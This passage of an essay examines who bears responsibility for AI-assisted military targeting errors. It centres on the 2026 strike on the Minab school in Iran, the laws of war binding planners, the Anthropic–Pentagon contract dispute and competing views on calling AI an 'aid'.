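Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, noticed that in practice somebody usually gets the blame. In a 2019 article, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the actions of an automated system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the people who built it.

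One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. In both cases the operators made mistakes, but people blamed them for failures that designers and managers had made much more likely.

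Matthias and Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible, while Elish worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. Both problems can occur in the same case, because an organisation that cannot find anyone truly at fault may be tempted to blame the nearest operator. The reprimand recommended for the Patriot officer in 2003 is a good example.

If an army named one accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, there would always be someone to question. But if that person were a lieutenant who could not slow the pace or see the evidence, the lieutenant would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a strike they had little control over.

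### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, according to an investigation described in the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. There is no final death toll. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168.

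The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Its play area was visible on Google Earth. An image from 1 December 2025 in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows people in front of the building.

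The Pentagon has not published an account of the causes. In March, American officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of old targeting data. Admiral Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

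In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound. The finding does not depend on whether a person or a program proposed the target. It is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

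Accounts of AI's role rely on unnamed officials and have changed over time. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound was probably on a list of targets that analysts had compiled over decades. The analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images. His sources thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, and even a search of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school.

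Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that Bloomberg in September cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes. Both that headline and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstate AI's role, since it was only one of the reported causes. IBTimes UK adds that American personnel reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school. The Decoder reports that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. Asked about flaws in its databases, the Defense Intelligence Agency pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

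Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). But its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had earlier said he expected people to remember the campaign as the first large combat operation "really driven" by this kind of technology, Democracy Now! reports.

The March and September accounts could both be true. People could have created the outdated record, and others could then have trusted a system that presented it as current. In that case, the software could have worked as designed, as Palantir says, while the military still relied on it too much, as the officials say.

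### Who could have known

Several groups of people were in a position to prevent the strike, though the public evidence does not show what each of them saw.

| People | What they could have known | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who maintained the target list | The school had been separate from the base for about ten years | Who wrote or read the note, and why the record did not change |
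| Lawyers and reviewers | Recent images showed a school in use | Whether anyone compared them with older ones |
| The officer who approved the strike | The age of the file, if the display showed it | What he saw and how long he had |
| The software's makers | Their system could pass on old data | Whether it gave any warning, or whether the military had asked for one |
| Officials who cut civilian-harm staff | Fewer people would be looking for such mistakes | Whether those staff would have checked this target |

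According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally recheck a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for image-recognition software to compare new and old pictures, but it is unclear whether anybody did. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, reports that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their posts. She cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan to misidentification. The officials who cut these posts therefore had good reason to know that misidentification would become more likely.

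Three reviewers can also catch no more errors than one if they rely on each other's checks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files are wrong, and each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors he looks for. If they work independently, all three will miss a given error only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and probably none of the 20 will get through. If the second and third assume that the first has checked the files, about four errors will get through. Each reviewer could then truthfully say that he followed the usual practice, so much of the blame belongs to whoever allowed that practice.

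Minab therefore does not look like the gap that Matthias described. The known failures were ordinary, and several people could have corrected the record without understanding how a neural network works. Someone may deserve blame even though nobody has publicly accepted it. The danger of a crumple zone remains, because the Pentagon could single out the last reviewer and say little about the database, the staffing or the pace.

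### What the law requires of planners

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers more people than the officer who gives final approval. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must obey the ban on excessive harm to civilians and also choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, the attack must stop. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that this last duty binds only people who have the authority and practical ability to stop an attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch treats the duties to verify a target and to cancel a mistaken attack as customary law that applied at Minab.

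The law judges planners by what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A Nuremberg tribunal applied a generous version of this rule to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. It acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him. A planner who relies on software can make a similar defence, but the modern duty to verify means he cannot accept the software's label for a target without checking it if he has a practical way to do so.

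What is feasible depends partly on the tools available. In 1944 nobody could have compared ten years of pictures of every building on a target list. If software can now do this in minutes, planners have a stronger duty to make that comparison. An army that buys AI to find targets faster will struggle to explain why it did not also use AI to check them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

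The need for speed sometimes excuses a less thorough check of a target. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away while an officer waits for another picture, and the law takes military needs into account. But a building stays where it is, and a commander who chooses to attack 1,000 targets in a day cannot reasonably argue that there were too many to check one that analysts had listed years earlier.

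Software can also make planners less likely to notice a problem. Under the protocol, if planners doubt whether a school is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not. But if the screen labels the school as military without showing a date or any uncertainty, the planner has no doubt, so the presumption does not apply.

A breach of these duties is not always a crime. Crootof argues that nobody is, or should be, criminally liable for an act in war that was not wilful. Some courts count recklessness as wilful, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in the case of a general who besieged Sarajevo, but carelessness is not enough. She accepts this high standard but thinks it leaves a gap, because neither international nor American law gives the victims of an accident a remedy. She wants new mechanisms to compensate them and to make accidents costly for the institutions that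 cause them.

The lack of legal consequences for such strikes is older than military AI. The American military disciplined 16 people for its 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz but charged nobody with a crime. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike on an aid worker's car in Kabul. If the Minab inquiry ends the same way, AI may have contributed to the deaths, but it will not have created this problem.

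### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that make military AI can try to limit how their customers use it. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon under terms that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk.

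According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the Pentagon's main argument is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a serious point about responsibility as well as supply. A commander can hardly answer for a tool if a company decides which of his lawful orders the tool will carry out. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how its country fights.

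Crootof writes that Anthropic had told the Pentagon Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. She thinks the company deserved to be believed, because contractors usually have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do. On this view, Anthropic acted as a responsible maker should by warning its customer that the product was unfit for a particular use. A maker can give such a warning without a contractual ban, but it has a reason to want a ban if it expects the customer to ignore the warning.

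The courts have so far reached different results. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

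On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. In the meantime the September ruling stands.

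These rulings concern whether the government may exclude a supplier, not who answers for a mistaken strike. Anthropic's two limits would probably not have prevented the one at Minab, because they covered only weapons that act by themselves and surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could still use Claude in software that helps people plan attacks. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Anthropic cannot find out how the Pentagon used Claude, it will struggle to correct any faults in it.

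The victims of a mistaken strike have little chance of holding a maker liable in an American court. Crootof notes that military contractors do not bear the usual liability for defective products. Families of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, reasoning that the law imposes no duty of care towards people the military directs force against in combat, even by mistake. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability, and no court decided whether poor design had contributed to the deaths.

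If the Pentagon insists on the right to use AI for any lawful purpose, it should accept more of the responsibility for those uses. The maker is still morally responsible for defects it knew about and did not disclose. Current law does little to enforce this division, since it largely shields both the military and its suppliers from liability to people they harm by accident.

### Whether the word "aid" clarifies responsibility

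Filler thinks that calling AI an aid makes responsibility clearer. Commanders have always delegated tasks to people and machines without giving up responsibility for the result. He sees no difference between a commander who acts on an algorithm's output without questioning it and one who orders an attack based on an unverified report. He attributes any gap in accountability to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not to anything inherent in the technology. He adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if a commander knows that using it would spare civilians whom a slower human process would kill.

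Elke Schwarz thinks the comparison with older tools hides what has changed. She argues that working with AI erodes officers' moral judgment, which would make them less able to take responsibility for what they approve. In a 2023 article, she and Neil Renic argued that systems which turn people into data make killing more systematic and weaken the restraint of those who take part. On this view, an army can keep a human in every formal role even as those people lose the judgment that made the roles important.

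Filler and Schwarz disagree less about the danger than about how to prevent it. Filler warns that AI can be a "moral car wash", in which layers of calculation let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own act. He also warns that claims of ignorance can shift blame from superiors to operators, which is close to Elish's crumple zone. But he thinks better training, clearer orders and carefully designed checks can prevent this. He wants commanders to show that they understand when a system is reliable before they may delegate lethal action to it. Schwarz doubts that officers will keep the necessary judgment if they work inside such systems every day.

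Filler is right that responsibility should follow authority, and this principle also applies to people other than the officer who approves a strike. Software gives more authority to the people who decide how old a record may be before it needs checking, how many targets a cell must process and what confidence level the program must reach. They may never see a target file, but their decisions affect thousands. Calling AI an aid can help investigators find these people, but it is misleading if the investigation stops at the officer who approved the strike.

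Filler also distinguishes being able to trace a decision from holding someone accountable for it. A log may show who opened the file on the Minab school, what the screen displayed and how long each person looked at it, but someone with authority over those people still has to read the log and act on it. While the Pentagon keeps its findings secret, the public cannot tell whether anyone has done so.
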